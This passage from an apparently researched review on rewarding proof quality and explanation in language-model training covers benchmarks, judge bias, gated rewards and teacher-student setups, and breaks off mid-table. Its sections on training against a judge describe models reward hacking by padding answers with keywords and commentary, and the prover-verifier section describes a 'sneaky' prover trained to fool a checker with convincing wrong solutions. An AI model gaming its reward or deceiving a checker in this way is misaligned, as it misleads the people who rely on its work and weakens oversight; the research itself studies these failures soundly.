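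| Diversity | A model sorts four attempts at a problem by technique and measures how spread out they are | Someone who wants the same answer every time |
| Adaptivity | A judge checks whether the model can write a correct proof with a requested technique | Nobody |

Conciseness is the original word count divided by the shortened one, so a low ratio is good. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs averaged 3.51 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.43. Diversity is the entropy of the technique groups,

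H = −Σ P(c) log P(c),

where P(c) is the share of a model's correct solutions that use technique c. Four solutions with one technique give 0, and two solutions with each of two techniques give log 2, or about 0.69.

Petrov and colleagues think adaptivity is the only measure with a better and a worse end, and they offer the others as a way to match a model to a reader. This is sensible for a benchmark, but training on a measure requires choosing which end to reward. In the calculator numbers example, a judge of computational ease should score Proof B higher, because it replaces sixteen divisions with one formula. A judge of cognitive simplicity might well score Proof A higher, since anyone who can divide can follow it.

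The benchmark compares two models only on problems that both solved. Petrov and colleagues found that models' failed proofs often look elegant, and that including them changed the ratings a great deal. The ratings of the five most accurate models fell in 18 of 20 comparisons with their earlier values, and those of the other eight rose in 26 of 32.

Among correct proofs, the three most accurate models lead on four of the five measures. But across all 13 main models, the rank correlation between accuracy and each measure except adaptivity is only 0.2 to 0.4, so greater accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee better scores on the others. With so few models, correlations this low are hard to distinguish from zero. Adaptivity has a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy, but it requires a correct proof by definition.

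Prompts that asked for a different proof style changed conciseness, computational ease and cognitive simplicity in the requested direction for nearly every model, but they also reduced accuracy. A request for easier proofs or lighter computation lowered the median model's accuracy by about 2 points. A strong request for brevity lowered it by 10.9 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 31.7, because models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. A reward for brevity would encourage the same shortcuts, so it would need a strict check for completeness.

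The diversity results suggest that a reward for proof quality is also limited by how few different arguments a model writes. On problems that people had solved in at least three ways, four attempts by the same model used only 1.78 distinct methods on average, so a group of four proofs will often contain just one or two different arguments.

### How often the judge agrees with people

Three ProofRank authors and one outside annotator compared pairs of proofs on conciseness, computational ease, cognitive simplicity, elegance and *insightfulness*, which they defined as whether a solution introduces ideas or techniques that transfer to other problems. Identical preferences counted as 100% agreement, opposite ones as 0%, and a preference paired with a tie as 50%.

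| | Agreement between people | Agreement of the automatic measure with people |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Computational ease | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% | 85.3% |
| Insightfulness | 85.1% | not tested |
| Elegance | 83.0% | not tested |

The judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with people on computational ease and cognitive simplicity about as often as people agreed with each other. People hardly agreed on conciseness, because two proofs were often wordy in different places. Always choosing the shorter proof matched their choices only 42.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

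Of the five qualities, insightfulness is the closest to explanation, and the annotators agreed on it most. But the benchmark doesn't score it, and the closest measure, cognitive simplicity, correlated with it at only 0.28. The human study was also small. The outside annotator judged 22 pairs on each quality, and agreement on elegance fell from 89.0% among the authors to 72.7% with the outside annotator.

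One of their examples shows why length is a poor guide to proof quality. The problem asks how many rooks fit on a 2025 × 2025 board if no rook may attack four others. The shorter, 526-word solution defines several sets of rooks and counts them by inclusion and exclusion. The longer, 653-word solution uses the fact that every rook must be the first or last in its row or column. If a rook away from the border is leftmost in its row, the border square at the left end of that row is empty, and the same reasoning applies in the other directions. Each such rook can therefore be matched with a different empty border square. So there are at most as many rooks as border squares, which number 4 × 2025 − 4 = 8,096, and filling the border reaches this limit. Both annotators called the longer solution wordier but also more elegant and more insightful.

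Petrov and colleagues first had the judge score each proof from 0 to 10. Those scores agreed with people only about 66% of the time, so they switched to having it compare pairs of proofs. This fits the evidence that mathematicians agree more when they compare proofs than when they rate them. In training, a proof's quality score could be the share of comparisons it wins against the other accepted attempts. Comparing every pair takes six comparisons for four attempts and 120 for 16, so large groups need much more compute.

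### Judging revisions to Mathlib

*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested judges on formal proofs, using past decisions by Mathlib's reviewers. Each of the test's 218 pairs comes from a different contribution and consists of the version first submitted and the version Mathlib accepted after review. The judge scores each version from 1 to 10 on five qualities: use of the existing library, suitable automation, clear structure, a good statement, and adherence to Mathlib's conventions. It sees one version at a time and can search the library as it stood before the contribution. Its verdict on a pair counts as correct if the accepted version scores higher.

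Six model judges were right on 63.5% to 80.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate and cost $1.39 per pair, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was the least accurate and cost 3 cents. Scoring four attempts at each of 10,000 problems, or 20,000 pairs of proofs, would cost roughly $28,000 with Sonnet or $600 with Flash. At ten judgements per proof, mathematicians would have to make about 400,000 judgements to cover the same proofs, which would surely cost far more.

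Two features of the test could make the judges look better than they are. Caldwell used Claude Sonnet 5 to pick the pairs that differed significantly, so the set may over-represent differences that this model notices. The accepted versions are also public, so a judge may have seen them during training. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about judges of theorems, whose scores may reflect memory of famous results.

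The judges were also noisy. When Caldwell reran a judge on the same pairs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts flipped; random verdicts would flip half the time. One comparison between two versions of the system gave p = 0.006 on one run and p = 0.34 on another.

The judges here mostly reward how well a proof fits a library. In one case, a contributor had re-proved a result that Mathlib already contained, and the accepted version replaced the proof with a one-line citation. Every judge correctly rated the first version lower, but the citation doesn't show a reader why the theorem holds.

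### Preferences that a rubric misses

A rubric can reward only what someone has put into words. In mathematics, written criteria and automatic checks miss 8% to 26% of the preference that Spangher and colleagues could predict from the full text. Their study covers 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, based on 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts. They trained a *full* model on the text, an *articulable* model on only the scores from criteria and checks, and a *verifiable* model on only the results of programs.

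They measured each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that the criteria miss is

(AUC of full model − AUC of articulable model) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

If the full model scored 0.70 and the articulable one 0.65, the share would be 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

Spangher and colleagues used four search methods to find the criteria, and estimated the value of undiscovered ones from how often the last round produced something new. They also removed misleading clues, such as signs of when someone posted. They avoid claiming that the remaining gap measures tacit knowledge.

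The programs predicted which answers were accepted on a mathematics question-and-answer site little better than chance, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria reached about 0.65. The most predictive criteria were whether every inference was justified, whether the argument was brief and clear, and whether it had hidden assumptions. The programs were much cruder than a proof checker, so their poor performance doesn't show that people ignore correctness.

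The written criteria miss things that could matter in training. When the articulable and full models picked different answers on that site, the asker had accepted the full model's pick 1.4 times as often as the articulable model's. Spangher and colleagues also had the two models rank AI-written texts in several fields. The full model's top-ranked text was at about the 70th percentile of the articulable model's ranking, but the articulable model's top-ranked text was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Selecting by written criteria therefore seems to lose more of the unwritten part of quality than selecting by the full model loses of the written part. No person judged these texts, so both rankings could be wrong.

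### Making quality depend on correctness

Suppose a judge gives each proof a quality score q between 0 and 1. The gated reward is

R = V(1 + kq),

where V is 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it is not, and k sets how much quality matters. It has the same form as the earlier reward for code that is easy to edit. The alternative is a plain sum, R = V + wq, in which quality counts whether or not the proof is correct. The table compares them on a group with one elegant wrong proof and three correct ones.

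| Attempt | q | Gated reward, k = 0.5 | Advantage | Sum, w = 4 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but elegant | 0.95 | 0 | −0.96 | 3.8 | +0.4 |
| Correct, clumsy | 0.2 | 1.1 | +0.14 | 1.8 | −1.6 |
| Correct, fairly clear | 0.6 | 1.3 | +0.34 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Correct, very clear | 0.9 | 1.45 | +0.49 | 4.6 | +1.2 |

Training with the gate makes all three correct proofs more likely, the clearest most of all, whereas training with the sum makes the wrong proof more likely and a correct one less likely. Under the sum, the wrong proof outscores the clumsy one whenever w × (0.95 − 0.2) > 1, or w is above about 1.33.

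A small w doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose all four attempts fail, with quality scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. If w = 0.5, the sum gives them advantages of +0.20, 0, −0.05 and −0.15, so on its hardest problems the model learns to write failed attempts with high quality scores. The gated reward gives all four an advantage of 0.

The gate also restores a training signal when every attempt succeeds. Four correct proofs with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 receive rewards of 1.1, 1.15, 1.3 and 1.45, so their advantages are −0.15, −0.10, +0.05 and +0.20. If the reward depended only on correctness, all four advantages would be 0.

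But this means training can now make a correct proof less likely. In a group of four with one failure, the worst case is one correct proof with q = 0 and two with q = 1. The rewards are then 0, 1, 1 + k and 1 + k, and the q = 0 proof's advantage is (1 − 2k)/4, which is negative when k is above 0.5. In a group of 16 with one failure, the limit on k falls to 1/14, about 0.07. A larger k isn't necessarily a mistake, but a model could lose reliable ways of proving things if the judge scores them low.

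Choosing a small k also gives less protection than it seems to. The original version of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every attempt is correct, k appears in both and cancels:

(kqᵢ − k × average q) / (k × standard deviation of q) = (qᵢ − average q) / standard deviation of q.

Suppose a judge gives four equally good proofs scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, and with k = 0.5, the largest advantage is 0.005. With the division, the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, whatever k is. Under a correctness reward, a group with two correct and two incorrect attempts gets advantages of +1 and −1. A hundredth of a point of judge noise can therefore produce a larger advantage than being correct does. Anyone using a gated reward should probably use Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, or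 treat close scores as ties.

Researchers have tested gates on other kinds of quality. *H²R* (2026) trains models on mathematics problems with a reward of 0.6 + 0.4q for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, where q measures the reasoning process. This is the gated formula with k = 2/3, scaled by 0.6. Accuracy was 45.65% with this gate, 41.30% with a softer one and 39.13% with none. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong answers earned a high process score. Accuracy fell as the gate weakened, as expected, but the drop may come from only a few problems, since the three accuracies would fit 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46.

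There is no agreed value for k. *StructReward* (2026), which concerns reasoning about images as well as text, uses weights that amount to k = 3, ignoring some smaller terms. *HaPRL* (2026), on agents that search images, multiplies correctness by quality, so R = Vq. In the group above, this would give the clumsy correct proof a reward of 0.2 and an advantage of −0.225, even though another attempt failed. Multiplying might suit a task where lucky guesses are common, but it seems too harsh for a proof that a checker has accepted.

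### What rubric graders reward in practice

Several groups already train models on prose proofs with a model as grader. They often describe the target as proof quality, but their rubrics mostly measure correctness.

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 Olympiad-style problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point marking scheme for each problem. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded, and 2 for showing that it eventually repeats. It also lists claims that earn nothing without proof, and gaps that cap the total at 5. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, marked 16 attempts at each problem against the scheme, and GRPO used the marks as rewards.

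The trained model scored 40% on a benchmark of Olympiad proofs, far above other models of its size, and 57% when it could reason at much greater length. But the grading scheme gives a complete proof 7 points whether it is illuminating or tedious. Like partial credit for failed programs, it makes finer distinctions among incomplete attempts but almost none among complete ones. The model learned style mainly from an earlier stage, in which it imitated 7,500 proofs by a much larger model. Qu and colleagues kept incorrect proofs in that set because those proofs could still teach proof writing.

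Other training recipes are similar. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a stage that moves from "answer correctness to proof quality", but the reward there is a single 0 or 1 for the whole proof. The grader in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) can also give 0.5. These are useful verifiers for prose and could supply V in a gated reward, but they don't supply q.

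Using a model to supply V makes the gate less secure, because a wrong proof that the grader accepts can also earn credit for elegance. ProofRank's correctness filter was right on 93.5% of 200 solutions, and most of its errors were accepting incomplete proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) addresses this problem by accepting a proof only if it passes eight separate readings. If the readings were independent, a flawed proof with a 50% chance of passing each one would pass all eight only 0.4% of the time, but a correct proof with a 95% chance would do so only 66% of the time. Lean avoids this trade-off, which is a good reason to try quality rewards on formal proofs first.

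### Noise and bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The last two terms affect training differently. Noise has no preferred direction, so over many groups it slows learning without changing what is learned. Averaging nine independent readings of each proof would cut the noise to a third. Bias shifts training the same way every time, and averaging more readings from the same judge doesn't reduce it.

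Some judges give higher scores to proofs that look more mathematical. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared judges' scores with the density of LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick, but was not significant for GPT-5.2 Pro. Dense proofs might have been better on average, but then GPT-5.2 Pro's scores should have risen with density too. The effect is small in evaluation, where it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. It could become much larger in training, because a model can add any number of symbols.

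Judges also favour their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check. When an output failed a criterion, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to mark it as passing if the judge had written it. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

This matters a great deal when comparing models, but perhaps less within a GRPO group, where every attempt comes from the same model. If a judge adds the same bonus to each accepted proof, subtracting the group's average removes most of it. But a judge that prefers a particular style would give the largest bonus to the attempts most typical of it, and training would make that style stronger.

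Checking a judge on a few examples can give false confidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 software repositories. Caldwell avoided this problem by tuning the ProofJudge rubric on 123 separate pairs.

A better check is to plant known errors and see whether the judge catches them. *Objects Without Morphisms* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of how models restate theorems in the language of another subfield. Its judges assessed truth, content and generality separately, with the authorship of each statement hidden. The judge caught all 28 statements that the researchers had deliberately made too general and raised no false alarms on 28 unaltered ones. A similar test for explanation could take a proof that mathematicians find illuminating,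 replace its key step with a call to automation, and check whether the score falls.

### When a model trains against its judge

A judge can agree well with people before training and badly afterwards, because the model learns to write whatever the judge overrates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a case in which an automatic optimizer was improving the instructions for another model. The judge gave extra credit for certain keywords, and the optimizer began adding a preamble full of them to every answer. A judge of explanatory quality might similarly overrate proofs that announce "the key idea" before every step.

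The most detailed measurements come from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Their reference panel was three leading models from different companies, none of which were used in training. At regular intervals, they counted the rubric items that the judge had newly credited but all three panel models rejected.

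| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model had lost a quarter of its gains by the end of training. The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size: accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement, crediting something the answer never stated, and accepting a related point in place of the right one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in similar proportions.

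Even after training with the strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while equally capable judges without a rubric preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise, less relevant, less factually accurate and worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because most rubric items reward the presence of something, so adding material raises the score.

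This is a serious concern for rubrics that score explanation. A model could satisfy sensible criteria such as "states the main idea" and "says where each hypothesis matters" by attaching a paragraph of commentary to every step. The proof would still be correct, so the correctness gate would not reject it. It might also resemble the First Proof solutions that referees criticized for explaining routine steps at length.

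*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes two defences. One is to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. The other, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model never faces quite the same rubric twice. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without it. In all four runs, this gap tracked the panel's score closely, and with the weak judge it stopped shrinking at about the point where real improvement stopped. None of these methods adds a missing criterion, so developers would still need people to compare proofs from before and after training.

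### Training on explanation itself

No published experiment up to early December 2026 appears to have trained a model on the explanatory quality of its proofs. Researchers have trained provers to write shorter proofs or use fewer tactics, and prose models on correctness and rigour. Caldwell suggests using ProofJudge scores as a reward but leaves this to future work, and Spangher and colleagues also leave a reinforcement learning run for later. So there is no direct evidence on whether such training would work.

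The closest experiments concern explanations other than proofs. *PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor for mathematics-style problem solving, using a judge that scores whole conversations on accuracy, guidance, and how well the tutor manages the student's mental load. *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (2026) trains a model to rank explanations of whether one sentence follows from another, then uses the ranking as a reward. Both show that developers can build a reward for explanatory quality. But a written proof, unlike a tutor, can't adjust to a student's replies.

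*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the clearest reason for caution. The researchers wanted explanations to help people decide whether a person or an AI had written a text. They had 1,819 people make 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations, trained a reward model on those choices, and used it to train a language model. The trained model's explanations often pointed to signs of human authorship in AI-written texts.

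This is because the reward model learned which explanations people liked, and those preferences carried almost no information about which explanations would lead people to the right answer. In the original choices, when the text was AI-written and one explanation pointed to an AI author and the other to a human, people preferred the one pointing to an AI only 50.8% of the time.

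## Scoring a solution by what its reader can do

A reward could measure what readers can do after reading an explanation, rather than which explanations they like. One fairly simple measure is whether they can tell a correct solution from a wrong one. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a model for *legibility*, which is how easily a less capable reader can do this with the model's solutions.

### Writing for a weaker reader

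Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained two language models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. A large *prover* writes solutions that end in a number, and a small *checker* (the paper calls it a verifier) scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Unlike Lean, the checker can give a wrong solution a high score. In the main run, it had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

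Training alternates between two phases:

1. The checker sees equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the checker. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the checker.

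The sneaky solutions then become part of the checker's training data, so a trick that worked in one round should fail in the next. One early sneaky solution to a problem about ages contains the error 5 × 9 = 36. A later one has correct arithmetic but multiplies by the wrong number from the problem, which is harder to spot.

The reward uses V′, the checker's score for a solution minus the average score of the other attempts in its batch, itself included:

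- if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role, R = V′;
- if V′ > 0 and it does not, R = −V′;
- if V′ ≤ 0, R = −1.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a gated reward, in which a solution that fits the prover's role earns the checker's raw score V and any other solution earns −2. The table compares the two rewards on four invented attempts by the helpful prover.

| Attempt | V | V′ | Main reward | Gated reward |
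|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong but convincing | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Under the main reward, a correct solution that the checker doubts earns no more than a wrong one. The gate fixes this but worked worse in training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the checker could tell them apart without learning much about correctness. This is a problem for a gate whose checker learns from the same outputs, but it shouldn't affect one that relies on Lean, which doesn't learn.

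For comparison, they trained another copy of the prover for correctness alone. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. This is much stronger evidence that a correctness reward can spoil a model's writing than anything from Lean, where Kim and Yun found that proof length stayed stable. The results may differ because Lean checks every line, while a program that checks only the final number doesn't constrain the text before it.

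In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could follow the solutions by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. They collected 15,983 judgements. People made nearly twice as many errors on the solutions optimized for correctness as on less optimized ones. The helpful prover's final solutions were as easy to judge as those of the model before training, and far more of them were correct. Writing for the checker also helped people, which is impressive because the checker had never learned from human judgements. Some of the difference may come from the time limit, though, because long solutions are harder to check in 45 seconds than short ones.

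The game made solutions more legible but raised accuracy less than training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% after the game and 80% after correctness-only training. This 20-point difference is the *legibility tax*. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

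Checkers with between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute gave similar results. With a checker at a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover filled its solutions with phrases about defining "useful concepts" and "useful notations". With a checker as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause. But the pattern makes sense, because a very weak checker can't check any solution, while a very strong one can check solutions that aren't clearly written.

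### Separating the solver from the writer

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the tax, because their prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem and another turn its working into a legible solution. Kim and Lee built a version of this.

They train a *solver* for correctness alone and then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solutions for a small checker and, like the prover in the original game, plays two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. The sneaky translator must argue for a wrong answer, and is given the right one so it can avoid it. The reward for each role is a function r(v, q), where v is the checker's score and q is 1 if the translation does what the role requires and 0 otherwise. Any translation with q = 1 earns more than any with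 q = 0, and among those with q = 1, more convincing translations earn more.

Kim and Lee analyse a game in which the checker commits to a strategy first and the translators respond as well as they can. They prove that a set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer;
- the checker fully accepts its translation whenever that answer is correct;
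- the checker rejects every solution with a wrong answer.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. More importantly, none of the conditions concerns the reasoning. A checker that solved every problem itself and ignored the text would satisfy them, even if the translator wrote nothing but "45". The translator needs to show its working only because a real checker is too weak to solve every problem itself.

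In the experiment, the solver and translator were copies of a 7-billion-parameter model and the checker had 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax nearly disappeared. But a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would also have avoided the tax, so this result doesn't show that the translations are easier to follow. Kim and Lee did not test that with people and report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. The usual tax may also be smaller than 22.3%, because their version of the ordinary game gave the prover no chance to reason before writing its solution.

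The reward can also favor convincing translations when the solver is wrong. With Kim and Lee's settings, a faithful translation of a wrong answer earns −2 if the checker finds it less convincing than average, and −v′ if it is more convincing, where v′ is its standardized score. In a group of four, v′ can't exceed about 1.73, so the more convincing translation always earns more. The reader is protected only by the checker's ability to recognize wrong answers.

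For theorems, this risk is smaller because Lean can confirm the solver's proof before anyone translates it. One model could search for any proof that Lean accepts, however ugly, and another could write it up for people. But Kim and Lee's test of faithfulness would then be useless, because every write-up ends with the same theorem and would pass even if its argument had nothing to do with the Lean proof. A developer would have to compare the steps as well as the conclusion.

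### Why an easy check may explain nothing

Proof A, which divides each of the sixteen calculator numbers by 37, is about as legible as a proof can be. A reader who knows only how to multiply can check each line without looking at the others. If a sneaky prover changed 147741 = 37 × 3993 to 147741 = 37 × 3983, one multiplication would expose the error. Proof B requires the reader to expand six terms by place value and factor the result, so a small checker is more likely to misjudge it. A reward for legibility would therefore probably favour Proof A, or at best treat the two as equal, even though Proof B is the one that explains why the numbers are divisible by 37.

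A checker's verdict is also less useful once Lean has accepted a proof. People want legible solutions mainly to catch mistakes, and Lean has already ruled those out in the formal argument. A reader's remaining questions are about why the theorem holds.

Legibility still matters for explanation. Someone who can't follow the steps of Proof B won't learn from it why 37 appears, and First Proof's referees found one solution both hard to check and unilluminating. Training for legibility would probably remove some obstacles to understanding, but it wouldn't give a model any incentive to look for Proof B.

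### Rewarding what a student model learns

A different kind of reward depends on whether a student model can solve problems after reading an explanation. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a teacher model each problem together with its solution, so its only job was to write an explanation connecting the two. Leaving out two small terms, the reward is

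R = U − 3S.

U measures how well the student can predict the solution after reading the explanation. It is the average log-probability the student assigns to the solution's tokens, which is 0 if the student is certain of every token and negative otherwise. S measures how unexpected the explanation itself is to the student. It is the average gap, measured by KL divergence, between the student's prediction of each token in the explanation and the prediction of the teacher, which has seen the solution. The two omitted terms add a little weight to the worst single token, so that a teacher gains less from hiding one confusing step in a long explanation.

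S is meant to stop the teacher from giving away the answer. Suppose one explanation reasons step by step, with U = −0.4 and S = 0.2, and another just copies out the solution, with U = −0.05 and S = 0.5. The copy would score higher without S, but with S it scores −1.55 and the step-by-step explanation scores −1.0.

Cetin and colleagues tested this by training a teacher without S, and it did learn to just repeat the solution. They then trained 7-billion-parameter students on explanations from different sources and averaged their scores on three math and science benchmarks.

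| Explanations used to train the student | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2 |
| From DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, with later editing | 46.6 |
| From the 7-billion-parameter teacher, full reward | 49.5 |
| From a teacher trained without the worst-token terms | 47.4 |
| From a teacher trained without S | 34.1 |

Students did worse with the copied solutions than with no explanations. A small teacher trained with the full reward outperformed a far larger model trained to solve problems. The reward was also a good predictor of how well students learned. Cetin and colleagues took 16 explanations of each problem from a teacher that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. The correlation between rank and the student's later performance was above 0.89.

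S resembles Morris's idea of a motivated proof, in which readers can see where each step could have come from. A step that no student would have expected lowers the reward, so the teacher has an incentive to prepare the reader for it. But the teacher could also raise its reward by avoiding unexpected ideas. For example, hardly any student would predict that McKay's proof about groups begins with lists of p elements whose product is 1. A teacher trained on S might introduce the lists through the simpler case p = 2, as McKay did, or it might look for a duller proof.

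Another reason for doubt is that explanations that suit a student model may not suit people. The teacher's explanations were 39% longer on average than the edited ones from DeepSeek-R1, partly because they included extra checks. One programming task is to calculate how many sheets are needed to print N pages double-sided. The answer is (N + 1)/2, rounded down, and the teacher's explanation tests this on one value of N after another. Most people would prefer a sentence explaining that adding 1 gives an odd last page its own sheet.

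Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sherpa*, used a more direct reward for a model that tutors a student in conversation:

R = student's accuracy after tutoring − student's accuracy before tutoring.

This is the same kind of gain as a reader's score with a proof minus the score without it. If every attempt in a group teaches the same problem to the same student, subtracting the group's average cancels the student's score on the first test out of the advantages. A developer could therefore skip that test when ranking explanations, though it still helps remove problems the student can already solve.

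Most of Xu and colleagues' simulated students also had a preference, such as wanting a plan, a comparison of two methods, or the reason why a step holds. A student ignored any message that didn't fit its preference and replied with a complaint, so the tutor had to work out what each one wanted. On average, students solved 36% of the test problems unaided, 48.6% after lessons from the untrained tutor and 69.0% after lessons from the trained one. The result for students who wanted reasons is the most relevant to explanation. The tutor never met this type in training, but these students' accuracy rose from 54.4% with the untrained tutor to 77.1% with the trained one.

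Part of this improvement must come from learning which messages the simulated students would accept, but the evidence from people is encouraging. In 960 comparisons, 96 high-school teachers preferred the trained tutor's replies 79.6% of the time, leaving out ties, and 80.4% of the time when the student in the conversation had asked for reasons. However, the teachers were judging which reply would teach better, and nobody measured whether a human student learned more.

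Xu and colleagues also tried penalizing the tutor directly for messages that a student rejected. On a separate tutoring benchmark, the tutor averaged 79.2% without the penalty, 70.6% with a small one and 66.0% with a larger one. Rewarding the result seems to have worked better here than adding rules about how to achieve it.

### Keeping the answer out of the test

Tutoring rewards need strict rules about giving away answers, because a student who has just seen the answer can repeat it. In Xu and colleagues' system, a language model blocks any message that reveals the final answer but lets partial solutions through. The judge in *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) is stricter and rejects a whole conversation if the tutor states the answer first, lays out the complete solution, or names the key method before the student has tried anything. Naming the method inside a question also counts, such as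 asking what happens "when you factor out x".

Leaks may be uncommon when nothing rewards them. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) reports an audit of several teacher models in which at most 5% of replies leaked confidential information, and the rate was lower when the teacher had not seen the answer. But Cetin and colleagues' teacher without S learned to do nothing except leak, so a low rate before training is weak evidence that the rate will stay low during training.

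None of these rules would work for a written proof, since a proof has to contain its key method and every step. If a student model reads Proof B and is then tested on whether calculator numbers are multiples of 37, it can copy the answer from the theorem.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) offers one possible defence. It shows a weaker model the first 2% of a solution's steps, then the first 4%, and so on, and records when the weaker model first gets the answer right. If this always happens at the first step, the stronger model has probably put its answer there. The measure therefore uses entropy, as ProofRank does for diversity, to give higher scores when first successes are spread out. This suits reasoning that ends in a number, but it would also penalise a proof that opens with its main idea, even though doing so often helps the reader.

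A better approach for proofs would be to leave the proof unchanged and ask the student about something it doesn't cover, such as the earlier question about reading four evenly spaced digits forwards and backwards. A program can check the answer, and only Proof B would help the student find it.

This has weaknesses too. If the questions were predictable, a model could add their answers to the end of its proof, so developers would have to choose questions after the model had finished writing. A strong student might also solve the problem unaided and get nothing from either proof.

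Even a student that has to answer from memory can benefit from a leaked answer, because it could memorize the answer without understanding it. In *RoDeL* (2026), a teacher writes questions and answers about a document, and a training step stores them in a small set of extra weights. The student then uses those weights to answer other questions, and the teacher's reward is the student's average score minus a penalty for invalid responses. Answering this way is closer to learning than answering with the text in view, but it requires a separate training step for every attempt in the group.

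### Testing people on a proof

Student models are only substitutes for people, and there is an established way to test whether people understand a proof. *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejía-Ramos, Fuller, Weber, Rhoads and Samkoff, 2012) is a guide to writing questions about seven kinds of understanding. Three concern individual statements: what they mean, what role they play in the logic, and how they follow from earlier ones. The other four concern the whole proof: its main ideas, its division into parts, how its method applies elsewhere, and how it works on an example. These seven overlap a good deal with Avigad's list of abilities.

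In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) used questions based on this model to test a new way of reading proofs. Their system takes an ordinary written proof, has an AI agent write a matching Lean proof, and links the two. A reader can choose a value for a variable and see every step worked out for that value. Clicking on a claim shows which steps it depends on, and choosing a value that breaks the theorem's assumptions shows which step fails.

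One of the theorems states that if a whole number x is greater than 2, then x² − 1 is not prime. The proof factors x² − 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1) and shows that both factors are greater than 1. The table gives four of the questions, slightly reworded, with suitable answers.

| Question | Answer |
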